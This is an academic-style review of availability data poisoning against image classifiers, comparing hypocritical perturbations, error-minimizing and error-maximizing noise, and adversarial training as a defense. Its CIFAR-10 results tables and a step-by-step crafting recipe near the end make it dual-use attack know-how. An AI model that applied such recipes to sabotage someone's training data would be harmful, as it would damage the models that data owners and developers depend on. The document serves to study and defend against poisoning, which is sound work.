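Adding weak features steadily lowers the victim's accuracy under the error-maximizing poison, eventually to well below chance. Under hypocritical perturbations, accuracy dips slightly and then recovers. With enough weak features, even the best clean classifier relies almost entirely on them, and tripling all their weights barely changes the prediction.

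A real victim network that had learned nothing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The 6.25% cited in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* is lower, which suggests that the victim had learned real features but attached them to the wrong classes, as the model predicts. In the model, hypocritical perturbations cannot push accuracy below chance, because all the weights keep their correct signs.

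### The model gets the order right but not the size

Tao and colleagues consider their experiments consistent with the theorem, and the two poisons do rank in the order it predicts. The paper does not compare the sizes of the effects, so the comparison below is calculated from its formulas.

With $d=10{,}000$, the model predicts that hypocritical perturbations cost the victim 2.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 they cost 33.3. Other values of $d$, $\eta$ and $\sigma$ do not close this gap. In the accuracy formula, the only thing about the victim that matters is the angle $\theta$ between its weights and the best weights for clean data. Tripling the weak features turns the weights by an angle that satisfies

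$$\tan\theta=\frac{2\sqrt s}{1+3s}.$$

This is largest at $s=1/3$, where $\theta$ is 30 degrees. There $\cos\theta$ is 0.866, so the number inside $\Phi$ shrinks by at most 13.4%. The resulting loss of accuracy is at most about 3.5 points, regardless of the noise level or the number of weak features.

Drops in percentage points are not entirely comparable, because guessing gives 50% accuracy in the model and 10% on CIFAR-10. A better measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that the poison removes. For hypocritical perturbations, this share is at most 13.4% in the model but was 39% on CIFAR-10, so the model still predicts far too little damage. The model does better on the error-maximizing poison, which removes all above-chance accuracy in the model at $d=10{,}000$ and removed 93% on CIFAR-10. However, this match is weak evidence, because changing $d$ can make the prediction almost anything.

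The assumed factor of three, which follows from setting the budget to $2\eta$, could be responsible. Tao and colleagues chose that budget for mathematical convenience. A larger one would strengthen the weak features more and could turn the victim's weights further. If the model's clean accuracy is the same as on CIFAR-10, and the number of weak features is the one that does the most harm, the perturbation would have to make the weak features about 17 times as strong as in clean data to remove 39% of the above-chance accuracy. A factor of 17 would fit the paper's informal explanation better than a factor of three does, since that explanation describes features that are prominent in the poisoned images and sparse in natural ones. But adjusting the factor could match any single result, so the match does not confirm the explanation.

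The assumption that the victim learns the best possible classifier is also doubtful. In the model, the victim always weights the strong feature correctly relative to the weak ones. Real networks often learn the easiest patterns and neglect other useful ones, which is how Tao and colleagues explain why their class-wide random noise works. A network that neglected the images' natural content would lose much more accuracy than the formulas predict.

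The model also does not distinguish class-wide hypocritical perturbations from image-by-image ones, because its best classifier is linear and the perturbation is therefore the same for every example in a class. On CIFAR-10, however, the class-wide version did far more damage to ordinary training, even though it came from the same kind of fixed crafting model.

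## 2021: why a fixed crafting model does less damage to ordinary training

In January 2021, a month before Tao and colleagues first presented hypocritical perturbations as a poison, Huang and colleagues released noise that also lowers the loss on the correct label. Both groups poisoned all of CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and trained a ResNet-18 on it in the ordinary way. The ResNet-18's natural accuracy was 61.35% with hypocritical perturbations and 19.93% with the noise from Huang's group. Since both methods push the loss in the same direction, the most likely cause of the gap is the crafting model, which Tao's group trained beforehand on clean images and Huang's group trained together with the noise.

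### Training the model and the noise together

Bilevel error-minimizing noise comes from a loop. On CIFAR-10, each round of the per-image version goes as follows:

1. Train the crafting model, a ResNet-18, for 10 steps on images that carry the current noise.
2. Hold the model still and update the noise on every training image, with 20 gradient steps of size $\epsilon/10$ in the direction that lowers the loss. The search starts from the image's existing noise and clips the result to the budget.
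3. Measure the model's error on the whole noisy dataset. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise start another round.

Twenty steps of $\epsilon/10$ add up to $2\epsilon$, so a single round can move a color value from one end of its allowed range to the other. In the class-wide version, all images of a class share one perturbation. The method computes it from a fifth of the training images, taking one gradient step per image and accumulating the changes. It stops once the error is below 10%.

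The stopping rule is based only on noisy images, so a model can satisfy it without having learned much about clean ones. The useless networks in the 2020 test-time experiments similarly scored well on hypocritically perturbed images.

Huang and colleagues report that poisoning CIFAR-10 takes roughly 60% of normal training time with per-image noise, or 10% with class-wide noise. Their normal training run was 60 epochs (passes over the data), so making the per-image noise took about as long as 36 epochs. Each round of noise updates needs 20 gradient passes over the dataset. Even if these are somewhat faster than training passes, only two or three rounds would fit in that time. The crafting model would then have had 20 or 30 training steps, compared with more than 20,000 in a full run at a typical batch size of 128. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the crafting model is close to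 untrained when the loop ends.

It also means that a fixed crafting model does not save much compute compared with this method. In the 2021 timings from Tao and colleagues, crafting hypocritical perturbations took about as long as one and a half training runs from scratch, or half a run for a poisoner who already had a classifier. The two groups' training runs differed, so this comparison is rough.

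Error-maximizing poisons can take more computing time than either, depending on how thoroughly the poisoner searches. Fowl and colleagues needed about six hours on four graphics cards to train a crafting model and poison CIFAR-10. They estimate that using a ready-made model and a single restart of the search would make this about eight times faster.

### A trained crafting model pushes features the right way

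If the crafting model was trained on clean images, noise that lowers its loss strengthens real class features, so what a victim learns from them also works on clean images. A nearly untrained model hasn't learned those features yet, so its loss falls when the noise matches whatever its early weights happen to respond to. The model then trains on images containing that noise, which pushes it to rely on the noise more.

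This account is an inference from the two procedures, but the artificial problem from the previous section allows a simple check of its first part. In that problem, the poisoner could shift each of $d$ weak features by $2\eta$, enough to triple or reverse it. Tao and colleagues analyzed the cases where all features move the same way and noted that the analysis extends to mixtures.

An untrained linear crafting model produces such a mixture. Its weights have random signs, so lowering its loss moves about half of the weak features toward the correct class and half away from it. The first half end up with means of $3\eta y$ and the second half with $-\eta y$. With $s=d\eta^2$ as before, the best classifier for this data has a squared length of about $1+5s$, and its natural accuracy is

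$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+s}{\sigma\sqrt{1+5s}}\right).$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the four cases compare like this:

| What the victim trained on | Natural accuracy, $d=10{,}000$ | Natural accuracy, $d=40{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 92.1% | 98.7% |
| Loss-lowering noise, trained crafting model | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Loss-lowering noise, untrained crafting model | 79.3% | 86.2% |
| Error-maximizing poison | 50.0% | 9.0% |

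With the same budget and the same objective of lowering the loss, the noise does five times as much damage at $d=10{,}000$ when the crafting model has learned nothing (12.8 points against 2.4). Half of that model's noise is in effect an error-maximizing poison. The calculation leaves out the second part of the account, in which the model and the noise adapt to each other, and it still predicts much less damage than Huang's group measured on real images.

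### The comparison under one set of conditions

The clearest side-by-side figures for ordinary training come from the 2022 paper by Tao and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 poisoned in five different ways.

| Training set | Crafting model | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 94.23% |
| Hypocritical perturbations | fixed, slightly robust | 75.92% |
| Bilevel error-minimizing noise | trained with the noise | 22.72% |
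| DeepConfuse | trained repeatedly, with a noise generator | 17.22% |
| NTGA | a neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network | 11.15% |
| Error-maximizing poison of Fowl's group | fixed, ordinarily trained | 8.60% |

Hypocritical perturbations do the least damage in the table, by more than 50 points. A fixed crafting model does not by itself make a poison weak, because the most damaging poison in the table came from one. It is a disadvantage only when the poisoner crafts perturbations to lower the model's loss.

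The 75.92% is well above the 61.35% of 2021, and the main known difference is the crafting model. The later paper targeted adversarial training, so it used a crafting model that had been briefly and mildly adversarially trained, which discourages reliance on non-robust features. An experiment with the opposite poison suggests that this matters a great deal. When Fowl and colleagues computed an error-maximizing poison from an adversarially trained ResNet-18, an ordinarily trained victim still reached 81.79% accuracy, against 6.25% with their usual crafting model. Other settings may also have changed between the two hypocritical experiments, so robustness may not explain the whole 15-point difference. For a poisoner targeting ordinary training, 61.35% is the more relevant figure.

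The two loss-lowering poisons differ in more than their crafting models. The 2021 hypocritical search used 100 steps of $\epsilon/5$, while the bilevel method used 20 smaller steps per round, so a weaker search is unlikely to explain the 2021 poison's weaker effect. But the groups also wrote separate code and trained their victim models for different lengths of time. A direct test would freeze one crafting model at several points in its training, compute noise from each version with the same search, and train identical victim models on the results. Without such a test, the effect of joint training remains an inference from experiments that differ in several ways.

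### One pattern for a whole class

One of the three class-wide attacks in the 2021 paper by Tao and colleagues complicates the account, because it lowers the loss of a fixed crafting model and still severely damages ordinary training. This attack, P4, is a hypocritical perturbation with one added restriction that every image in a class must receive the same change. P3 is the error-maximizing equivalent, while P5 uses no crafting model and draws a random pattern for each class. After ordinary training, the victim's natural accuracy was 9.40% for P3, 13.58% for P4 and 10.12% for P5.

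Comparing the P4 result with those for per-image noise shows where joint training makes a difference. All four figures are for a ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255.

| Loss-lowering noise | A separate perturbation for each image | One perturbation for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed crafting model (Tao's group, 2021) | 61.35% | 13.58% |
| Jointly trained crafting model (Huang's group) | 19.93% | 16.42% |

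Sharing the perturbation across a class takes away another 48 points with a fixed model, but fewer than four with a jointly trained one. So a fixed crafting model can produce very harmful loss-lowering noise if the noise is forced to be the same for every image with the same label. The jointly trained model seems to achieve nearly the same effect without that restriction.

Random class-wide noise works because it is easy to detect. In P5, each color value of a class's pattern is a random number between $-8/255$ and $8/255$. Suppose a simple detector multiplies an image by each of the ten patterns, value by value, adds up the products and picks the class with the highest total. With colors on a scale from 0 to 1, the pattern added to the image contributes about 1.0 to its class's total. The original picture contributes a roughly random amount to each total, with a standard deviation of about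 0.25. This detector would pick the right class for more than nine images in ten without using any features of the objects shown. If every image instead has its own random noise, the images in a class share no noise pattern, and the noise is almost harmless. Fowl and colleagues measured a natural accuracy of 90.52% after training on CIFAR-10 with plain random noise.

When an easy pattern predicts the label, a network often fails to learn the rest of the picture. Tao and colleagues showed this in their 2021 paper with a dataset that Shah and colleagues had designed for the purpose. Each image has a handwritten digit on top and a CIFAR-10 photograph below. A zero always comes with a car and a one with a truck, so either half is enough to predict the label. An ordinarily trained VGG-16 scored 99.9% on these images. When the digits were random, it scored 49.1%, which is about chance, even though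 the photographs still matched the labels. A ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 gave similar results.

Networks trained on class-wide noise behave similarly. Huang and colleagues added the pattern for a randomly chosen wrong class to clean test images and counted how often the network predicted that class. When at least 80% of the training data carried error-minimizing noise, the network predicted it for about three in four images. The noise can also work when it covers only part of the image. A randomly placed 16-by-16 patch of class-wide noise, a quarter of the image's area, lowered natural accuracy to 19.19%, while an 8-by-8 patch lowered it only to 87.23%.

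How strongly a network prefers such patterns depends on its architecture. P5 was the class-wide attack that failed on DenseNet-121 in the earlier transfer tests, and Tao and colleagues suggest that this network has only a slight bias toward random patterns. Those tests used an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, whereas a random pattern at 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1, so a stronger version might have worked on the DenseNet. However, the smaller budget was enough for the attack to work on the other networks.

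P5 also took only 0.1 minutes to generate and did more damage than DeepConfuse, which took five days. But a victim can find it by averaging the images in each class, and Huang and colleagues warn that class-wide noise is more easily exposed. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and averaging them reduces the random variation in each color value to about 0.0035, while the noise has a typical size of 0.018. The pattern would stand out as fine speckle on a blurred average picture. Per-image noise avoids this if its perturbations differ enough to cancel out.

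### Shortcuts in per-image noise

Huang and colleagues argue that their class-wide noise works because it is correlated with the label, so the victim learns the noise instead of the content. They see no explicit correlation of this kind in their per-image noise, which they argue works because a model learns nothing from examples whose error is already low.

The second explanation has two problems. First, the noise makes the loss low for the crafting model, but the victim starts from different random parameters. A new ten-class network has a loss of about 2.3 on any image, noisy or not, and training will reduce it by whatever means is easiest. Second, low loss doesn't distinguish the two poisons. Hypocritical perturbations also lower a trained model's loss, and the model classifies the perturbed images perfectly, yet these perturbations do far less damage.

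*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) offers a single explanation for both kinds of noise. It reports that the perturbations alone are almost linearly separable, so a linear classifier can sort nearly all of them by label. Per-image noise can therefore look different on every picture and still contain a simple signal that predicts the class. The paper calls such a signal a shortcut, which is easy to learn from the poisoned training set but missing from clean test images.

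How quickly a network learns the poison also appears to matter. *Poisons That Are Learned Faster Are More Effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) reports that when a poison lets the training loss fall sooner, the victim's peak test accuracy is lower. The learning curves from Huang and colleagues fit this. A network trained on class-wide random noise first learned useful features and lost them only after about epoch 15, so a victim could avoid the damage by stopping early. With class-wide error-maximizing noise, accuracy peaked at 50% before it fell. Error-minimizing noise remained effective throughout training.

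If shortcuts are the explanation, hypocritical perturbations from a fixed model are a poor shortcut because they overlap with the real content of the images. They add features that the victim would have learned anyway, in a form that varies from picture to picture. This explanation fits the measured accuracies but needs a separate test. Linear separability alone cannot determine how much damage a perturbation does, because in the artificial problem hypocritical perturbations are perfectly separable by label and yet hardly harm the best possible classifier. The damage must also depend on how much a network still learns from the rest of the image once it can fit the labels using an easy signal.

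### Error-maximizing poisons teach real features under wrong names

Fowl and colleagues' strongest error-maximizing poison reduced the victim model's accuracy on clean images to 6.25%, which is below chance. This is a sign that the model learned real features but attached them to the wrong classes, since a shortcut alone would leave accuracy at chance.

To test this, Fowl's group trained new networks on the same poisoned images, but gave each image the label that the crafting network assigned to it after perturbation. A perturbed dog that the crafting network classified as a cat was now labeled "cat". Natural accuracy rose from 6.25% to 78.98%, or to 75.69% when they used the crafting network's full list of class probabilities as the label. The perturbed images therefore contained most of what a network needs to classify clean images. The group notes that a victim cannot use this relabeling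 as a defense, because it requires the crafting model, and training that model requires the clean data.

Another possible explanation was that labels from the crafting network might reveal where it draws the boundaries between classes, whatever images they are attached to. As a control, Fowl and colleagues had the crafting network label house-number photographs from SVHN and trained a ResNet-18 on those. It reached 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is above chance, so the labels carry some information, but most of the recovery must have come from features in the perturbed images.

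The victims' mistakes support the same conclusion. When the poisoner pushed every dog toward "cat", the victim later called clean cats dogs. It also classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images without their perturbations. So a poison doesn't have to stop a model from fitting its training data, and this one worked by teaching the victim to rely on the perturbations.

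In another experiment, Fowl and colleagues removed every picture of a cat from a relabeled dataset. Their relabeling rule moved each label three places along the list of classes, so the images labeled "cat" were pictures of airplanes with cat features added. The network trained on this dataset could still recognize clean images of cats.

The poison depends on this misnaming, so it works best when the misnaming is consistent. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, pushing images toward any wrong class lowered natural accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%. Pushing all images in a class toward the same wrong class lowered it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues think the untargeted search pushes images toward a few classes, which makes the added features less useful for telling labels apart, so the network ignores them. On CIFAR-10, which has only 10 classes, the two versions worked about equally well.

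This dependence may help explain a disagreement between the groups. Huang and colleagues had found that per-image error-maximizing noise did not stop a network from learning, which led them to try the opposite direction. They used an untargeted search of 20 steps. Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps and random image transformations during the search, and their poison weakened as they shortened it: the victim's accuracy was 9.87% with 100 steps, 16.53% with 50, and 76.35% with a single-step attack. They also warn that untargeted poisons vary a lot with the starting point of the search, and say that they report one of their better ones. These differences do not fully explain the failure at 20 steps, but the later results are more convincing, since Tao and colleagues obtained 8.60% with the same kind of poison in their own comparison.

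Hypocritical perturbations add features of the class each image is already labeled as, so relabeling the images with the crafting model's predictions would change almost nothing.

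## 2021: adversarial training restores natural accuracy

The victims in the last two sections trained in the ordinary way. Tao and colleagues designed their poisons to test a victim who trains adversarially. Their argument for this defense is that if the poisoner moved an image by at most $\epsilon$, the original lies within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned image. A model that correctly classifies everything within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned image therefore also classifies the original correctly, even though the original isn't in its training data.

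Take a color value of 100 that the poisoner raises to 108. With a defense budget of 8, adversarial training searches the range from 100 to 116 for the value that gives the model the highest loss. The original value is in that range, so its loss cannot be higher than the maximum. With $p_i$ for the poisoner's perturbation and $\delta$ for the defender's,

$$L(f(x_i),\,y_i)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x_i+p_i+\delta),\,y_i),$$

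because one of the perturbations open to the defender is $\delta=-p_i$, which undoes the poison.

### A bound for every poison within the budget

The paper's Theorem 1 extends this from single images to whole data distributions. It uses a version of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another. This version counts only the longest single move and treats a label change as an infinitely long move. The ball of radius $\epsilon$ around a distribution $\mathcal D$, written $\mathcal B(\mathcal D,\epsilon)$, therefore contains every distribution that a poisoner could make from $\mathcal D$ by moving each example at most $\epsilon$ without changing its label.

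Let $R_{\text{nat}}$ be the expected loss on examples as given, and $R_{\text{adv}}$ the expected loss after the worst perturbation of each example within $\epsilon$. For any classifier $f$, any clean distribution $\mathcal D$ and any poisoned distribution $\widehat{\mathcal D}$ in the ball around it,

$$R_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal D)\ \le\ \max_{\mathcal D'\in\mathcal B(\widehat{\mathcal D},\epsilon)}R_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal D')\ =\ R_{\text{adv}}(f,\widehat{\mathcal D}).$$

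The inequality holds because distance is symmetric. If $\widehat{\mathcal D}$ is in the ball around $\mathcal D$, then $\mathcal D$ is in the ball around $\widehat{\mathcal D}$, so the maximum loss over that ball is at least the loss on $\mathcal D$. The equality holds because the worst distribution in the ball moves each example to its own worst nearby point, the point that the inner search of adversarial training looks for.

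The theorem holds however the poisoner chose the perturbations, so it covers poisons invented after 2021 and even a poisoner who knows the victim's network. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) restates it, and *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) still cites it as the theoretical reason for using adversarial training against these poisons.

The defense budget must be at least as large as the attack budget. If it is smaller, the original image may lie outside the range that the defender searches, and the bound no longer applies. Raising the defense budget above the attack budget keeps the bound valid but makes it looser.

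Even with equal budgets, the guaranteed accuracy can be far below the measured accuracy. In their 2022 paper, Tao and colleagues ran PGD-AT on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and measured 82.17% natural accuracy and 46.99% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong combination of test-time attacks. A poison that changes nothing is within the budget, so the bound applies here too, and the natural accuracy it guarantees is at most 46.99%. The theorem gives a good reason to try adversarial training, but it does not explain why natural accuracy is as high as 82%.

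The argument is exact for the training images, but not for the distribution they come from. If the worst-case loss around a poisoned training image is low, so is the loss on its clean original. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that achieving low loss on new images relies on generalization, as in most machine learning. They also assume that the victim shuffles the images. If the order mattered, a poisoner might exploit it in ways the theorem does not cover. PGD may also miss the worst perturbation, so they suggest replacing it with training methods that give a certified limit.

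### The defense on CIFAR-10

The main experiment used the $\ell_\infty$ norm and a budget of 8/255 for both the attacker and the victim. For PGD-AT, the victim's search took seven steps from a random starting point inside the budget. The comparison also included two variants of adversarial training, GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images near the boundary between classes, and FAT ("friendly" adversarial training), which uses milder perturbations that only just fool the model. As a control, another victim added random noise of the same maximum size to the training images. The table gives the natural accuracy of a ResNet-18 in percent.

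| Training set | Ordinary | Random noise | PGD-AT | GAIRAT | FAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 | 81.90 | 87.43 |
| DeepConfuse | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 | 79.96 | 85.51 |
| Error-maximizing poison | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 | 79.61 | 86.05 |
| Hypocritical perturbations | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 | 82.68 | 88.98 |
| Class-wide error-maximizing | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 | 82.05 | 84.39 |
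| Class-wide hypocritical | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 | 82.81 | 84.22 |
| Class-wide random | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 | 82.28 | 87.78 |

All three kinds of adversarial training reach almost the same accuracy when the training data is poisoned as when it is clean. The largest loss is 3.2 points, for FAT on the class-wide hypocritical noise. The error-maximizing poison lowers accuracy by 79 points under ordinary training but by one point under PGD-AT. Each figure is from a single run, so differences of a point or two between poisons mean little, but the recovery is far too large to be chance.

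Random noise does not work because it almost never points in the direction of the poison. In a linear model with 3,072 equal weights, the worst perturbation within the budget changes the margin 96 times as much as a typical random one. Training on random noise therefore has very little effect on how the model responds to the poisoner's particular change.

Fowl and colleagues tested adversarial training on their own error-maximizing poison and got a similar result. It brought natural accuracy to 83.01%, averaged over five runs, while random noise left it at 6.55%. They list this as a limitation of their method and note that adversarial training had worked against every previous availability attack on deep networks. Their result is stronger evidence than the same figure from Tao's group would be, because Fowl's group had reason to want their poison to work.

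The defense also helped in the other settings Tao and colleagues tried, including four more victim architectures and a two-class subset of ImageNet with a budget of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. In the image-rotation task, adversarial training on some poisoned data gave slightly better features for later classification than ordinary training on clean data.

### Choosing the defense budget

A victim usually doesn't know how large the poisoner's perturbations are, so Tao and colleagues tested a range of defense budgets against a fixed attack budget of 0.5 under the $\ell_2$ norm. Against both hypocritical perturbations and the error-maximizing poison, natural accuracy was highest at a defense budget of about 0.25. The best budget was about 0.4 for the class-wide versions of these two poisons, and about 0.1 was enough to remove most of the effect of class-wide random noise. Larger budgets lowered accuracy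 slightly, while budgets that were too small left much of the damage.

So the best results came from defense budgets that the theorem does not cover. The bound holds when the defense budget equals the poison's, but a victim who cares only about natural accuracy may do better with a smaller one, because adversarial training lowers natural accuracy more as its budget grows. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) reports that adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 gives 88.31% accuracy at a defense budget of 2/255, 86.41% at 4/255, 80.59% at 8/255 and 60.15% at 16/255. With the paper's own poison in the training set, 4/255 gave the best result of the four.

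A poisoner's obvious response is to use a larger budget than the defender. Some later poisons are designed to survive adversarial training, but according to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, two of them, REM and SEM, work only when the defender's budget is less than half the poisoner's.

The shape of the allowed changes matters as well as their size. For example, ordinarily trained networks had ignored the photographs in the digit-and-photograph dataset, and Shah and colleagues had tried to fix this with adversarial training, without success. They let every pixel change by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is too little to turn a zero into a one, so the digits remained a reliable signal.

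Tao and colleagues let the digit pixels take any value and kept the photograph fixed. When the digits in the test images were random, a VGG-16 trained this way scored 91.2%, compared with 51.6% for one trained with the uniform limit. This fits the theorem, but it is a favorable case because the defenders knew exactly which part of the image to distrust.

### What the defense costs

On clean CIFAR-10, PGD-AT lowers natural accuracy by 9.4 points, nearly tripling the error rate, while FAT lowers it by 7.2 points. The drop is much larger on ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 on unpoisoned data. Tao and colleagues also warn that adversarial training may widen differences in accuracy between groups.

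Adversarial training also takes more computing time. With a seven-step search, each update of the model takes eight gradient computations instead of one. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* treats this as a success for the poisoner, since anyone who trains on the data without permission has to do the extra computation and still doesn't recover the full accuracy. That is fair if the data's owner only wants to make unauthorized training slower, but the effect is much smaller than the near-total loss of accuracy that the same poisons cause under ordinary training.

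Whether the defense is worthwhile depends on how likely poisoning is. Suppose a victim must choose between ordinary training and PGD-AT without knowing whether all of CIFAR-10 is poisoned or none of it is. By the accuracies in the table, PGD-AT has higher expected accuracy if the chance of an error-maximizing poison is above about 12%. For hypocritical perturbations, the threshold is about 27%, because they do less damage to ordinary training. A victim with some trustworthy test images can avoid guessing by training in the ordinary way first and using adversarial training only if accuracy on those images is poor.

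Adversarial training is mainly useful when almost all of the training data comes from a poisoned source. When Fowl and colleagues left a fifth of CIFAR-10 clean, ordinary training reached 88.23% accuracy, more than PGD-AT achieved in Tao's experiments even with all the images clean. Tao and colleagues suggest combining adversarial training with extra clean data, which further raised its accuracy on the SVHN house-number dataset.

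### Dropping reversed features and shrinking exaggerated ones

The artificial problem with one strong feature and many weak ones shows how adversarial training counters each poison. Both poisons shift the weak features by $2\eta$, and the defender now has the same budget. To make the model's task harder during training, the defender's search can move every feature's average toward zero by that amount. The best linear classifier under these shifts gives each feature a weight equal to its average reduced in size by $2\eta$, or zero if the average is no larger than $2\eta$.

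After the error-maximizing poison, each weak feature has an average of $-\eta$ in class $+1$. This is smaller in size than the defense budget, so its weight becomes zero. The strong feature keeps a positive weight, and the victim classifies clean examples with that feature alone. After hypocritical perturbations, the average is $3\eta$, and subtracting $2\eta$ leaves $\eta$, the value in clean data. The resulting weights are

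$$w_{\text{P1, robust}}\propto(1,\,0,\dots,0),\qquad w_{\text{P2, robust}}=(1-2\eta,\ \eta,\dots,\eta).$$

The poisoner did not shift the strong feature, but the defender's search lowers its average all the same, which is why its weight is $1-2\eta$ instead of 1. With $\eta=0.01$, the weak features therefore get 1.02 times their proper weight relative to the strong one, compared with 3 times after ordinary training. With $s=d\eta^2$ as before, natural accuracy is $\Phi(1/\sigma)$ in the error-maximizing case and

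$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-2\eta+s}{\sigma\sqrt{(1-2\eta)^2+s}}\right)$$

in the hypocritical case. The paper's Theorem 3 states that, for $0<\eta<1/3$, both are higher than what ordinary training achieves on the same poisoned data. It covers only linear classifiers, because the nonlinear problem is much harder. With $\sigma=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the formulas give:

| Weak features, $d$ | Error-maximizing, ordinary training | Error-maximizing, adversarial training | Hypocritical, ordinary training | Hypocritical, adversarial training |
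|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80.5% | 84.1% | 82.7% | 85.3% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 89.7% | 92.1% |
| 40,000 | 9.0% | 84.1% | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Adversarial training recovers nearly all the accuracy of the best clean-data classifier when the training data contains hypocritical perturbations. It also prevents the harm from the error-maximizing poison, but the resulting classifier gains nothing from the weak features.

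Under the same rule, a defense budget of $\eta$, half the attack budget, is enough to reduce the weak weights to zero for the error-maximizing poison, which agrees with the best value found on CIFAR-10. For hypocritical perturbations, the best budget in the model is $2.02\eta$, slightly above the attack budget, whereas the networks again did best at about half the attack budget. The comparison is loose because the model uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm and those tests used $\ell_2$, but the model leaves out some of the harm that a large budget does in a real network.

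### Better natural accuracy than from clean data

In the CIFAR-10 results table, adversarial training on hypocritically perturbed data gives higher natural accuracy than adversarial training on clean data. The Gaussian model predicts this. In clean data, the weak features have an average of $\eta$, so a defense budget of $2\eta$ removes them and leaves the victim with only the strong feature. Hypocritical perturbations make the weak features large enough to remain after the defense, and since these features still correlate with the correct label, the victim classifies clean examples better.

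| Training set, after PGD-AT | Gaussian model, $d=10{,}000$ | CIFAR-10, 2021 (one run) | CIFAR-10, 2022 (mean of three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.1% | 85.18% | 82.17% |
| Error-maximizing poison | 84.1% | 84.18% | 77.35% |
| Hypocritical perturbations | 92.1% | 86.74% | 88.07% |

The 2021 gain of 1.6 points would be weak evidence by itself, although GAIRAT and FAT show gains too. The 2022 experiment by Tao and colleagues is much more convincing because natural accuracy rose by 5.9 points, with a standard deviation between runs of about one point. It also rose from 93.95% to 96.06% on SVHN and from 56.15% to 62.22% on CIFAR-100. These gains may be larger than in 2021 because the crafting model was slightly robust. In the same test, the error-maximizing poison from Fowl's group lowered natural accuracy by 4.8 points, which the Gaussian model does not predict.

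Hypocritical perturbations are therefore a poor choice for an owner who wants to keep others from training an accurate classifier, because they do the least damage to ordinary training and help a victim who trains adversarially. But the extra accuracy comes from non-robust features, which a small perturbation at test time can reverse, and Theorem 1 bounds only the loss on unaltered images. In the example where the poisoner raised a color value from 100 to 108, the defender trains on values from 100 to 116, but an attacker who perturbs the clean image at test time can lower the value to 92.

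In 2021, Tao and colleagues measured some robust accuracies on SVHN, saw that the poisons affected them differently, and recommended further study. Their follow-up found that hypocritical perturbations substantially lower robust accuracy, even when the attack and defense budgets are equal.

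## January 2022: loss-lowering noise aimed at robust accuracy

Developers use adversarial training mainly because they expect someone to perturb the model's inputs once it is in use. A poison that leaves natural accuracy intact can still damage the model's robustness to such perturbations. Tao and colleagues posted a paper about this possibility in January 2022 and presented it at NeurIPS later that year.

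They call this kind of poisoning a stability attack. The poisoner still makes small changes to correctly labeled images, but now wants the victim's model to have a high loss on test images that another attacker has also perturbed:

$$\max_{\|p_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_P(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

As before, $f_P$ is the model that the victim trains on the perturbed images. The inner maximum is the only change from the usual goal of availability poisoning. A poisoner gains nothing from this attack if the victim trains in the ordinary way, because the resulting model has almost no robustness to lose. In the paper's tests, a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way on clean data had a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

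Low robust accuracy hurts the victim only if someone attacks the finished model. The paper's example is a spam filter whose developers collect messages from unknown senders, label them correctly and use them for adversarial training. A spammer would have a motive to plant altered messages in the training data and to disguise later ones. Tao and colleagues add that adversarial training usually needs more data than ordinary training, which may make developers less careful about where they get it.

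### The recipe

The new objective is even harder to solve than the original two-level problem, so Tao and colleagues again used a fixed crafting model as a shortcut. For CIFAR-10, the recipe is:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the clean images for 10 epochs of adversarial training, with a crafting budget of 2/255.
2. Fix this model. For each training image, take 100 gradient steps of size 0.8/255 that lower its loss on the correct label, keeping the total change within 8/255.
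3. Release the perturbed images with their original labels.

The main change from 2021 is in the first step, where the earlier method trained the crafting model in the ordinary way. The computing time stayed about the same. In one timing by Tao and colleagues, training the crafting model took 18.5 minutes and making the perturbations took 17.3 minutes.

The victim trains a new network on the perturbed images with PGD-AT for 100 epochs. The defense budget is 8/255, equal to the attack budget, which is the usual choice and the one the 2021 theorem requires.

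### How the poison cancels the defense

The paper explains the attack with the artificial problem from 2021, in which one strong feature has mean $y$ and $d$ weak features have mean $\eta y$. This time the poisoner also shifts the strong feature.

A linear crafting model trained on clean data gives every feature a positive weight, so the perturbation that lowers its loss most moves every feature by $\epsilon$ toward the correct class. The victim therefore receives $x+y\epsilon\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the worst perturbation that adversarial training can find lowers the margin by $\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$. The margin during training is

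$$y\,w\cdot(x+y\epsilon\mathbf 1)-\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|\;=\;y\,w\cdot x+\epsilon\sum_j\big(w_j-|w_j|\big).$$

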